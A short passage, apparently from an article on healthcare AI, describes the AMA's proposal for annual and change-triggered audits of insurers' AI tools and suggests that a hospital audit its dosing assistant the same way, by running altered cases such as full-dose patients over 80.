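The AMA has proposed that insurers' AI tools be audited at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines. A hospital could audit its dosing assistant on the same schedule. The auditor could spend an afternoon running hundreds of altered cases through the software, including patients over 80 who need the full dose, which no clinician could do during an appointment.
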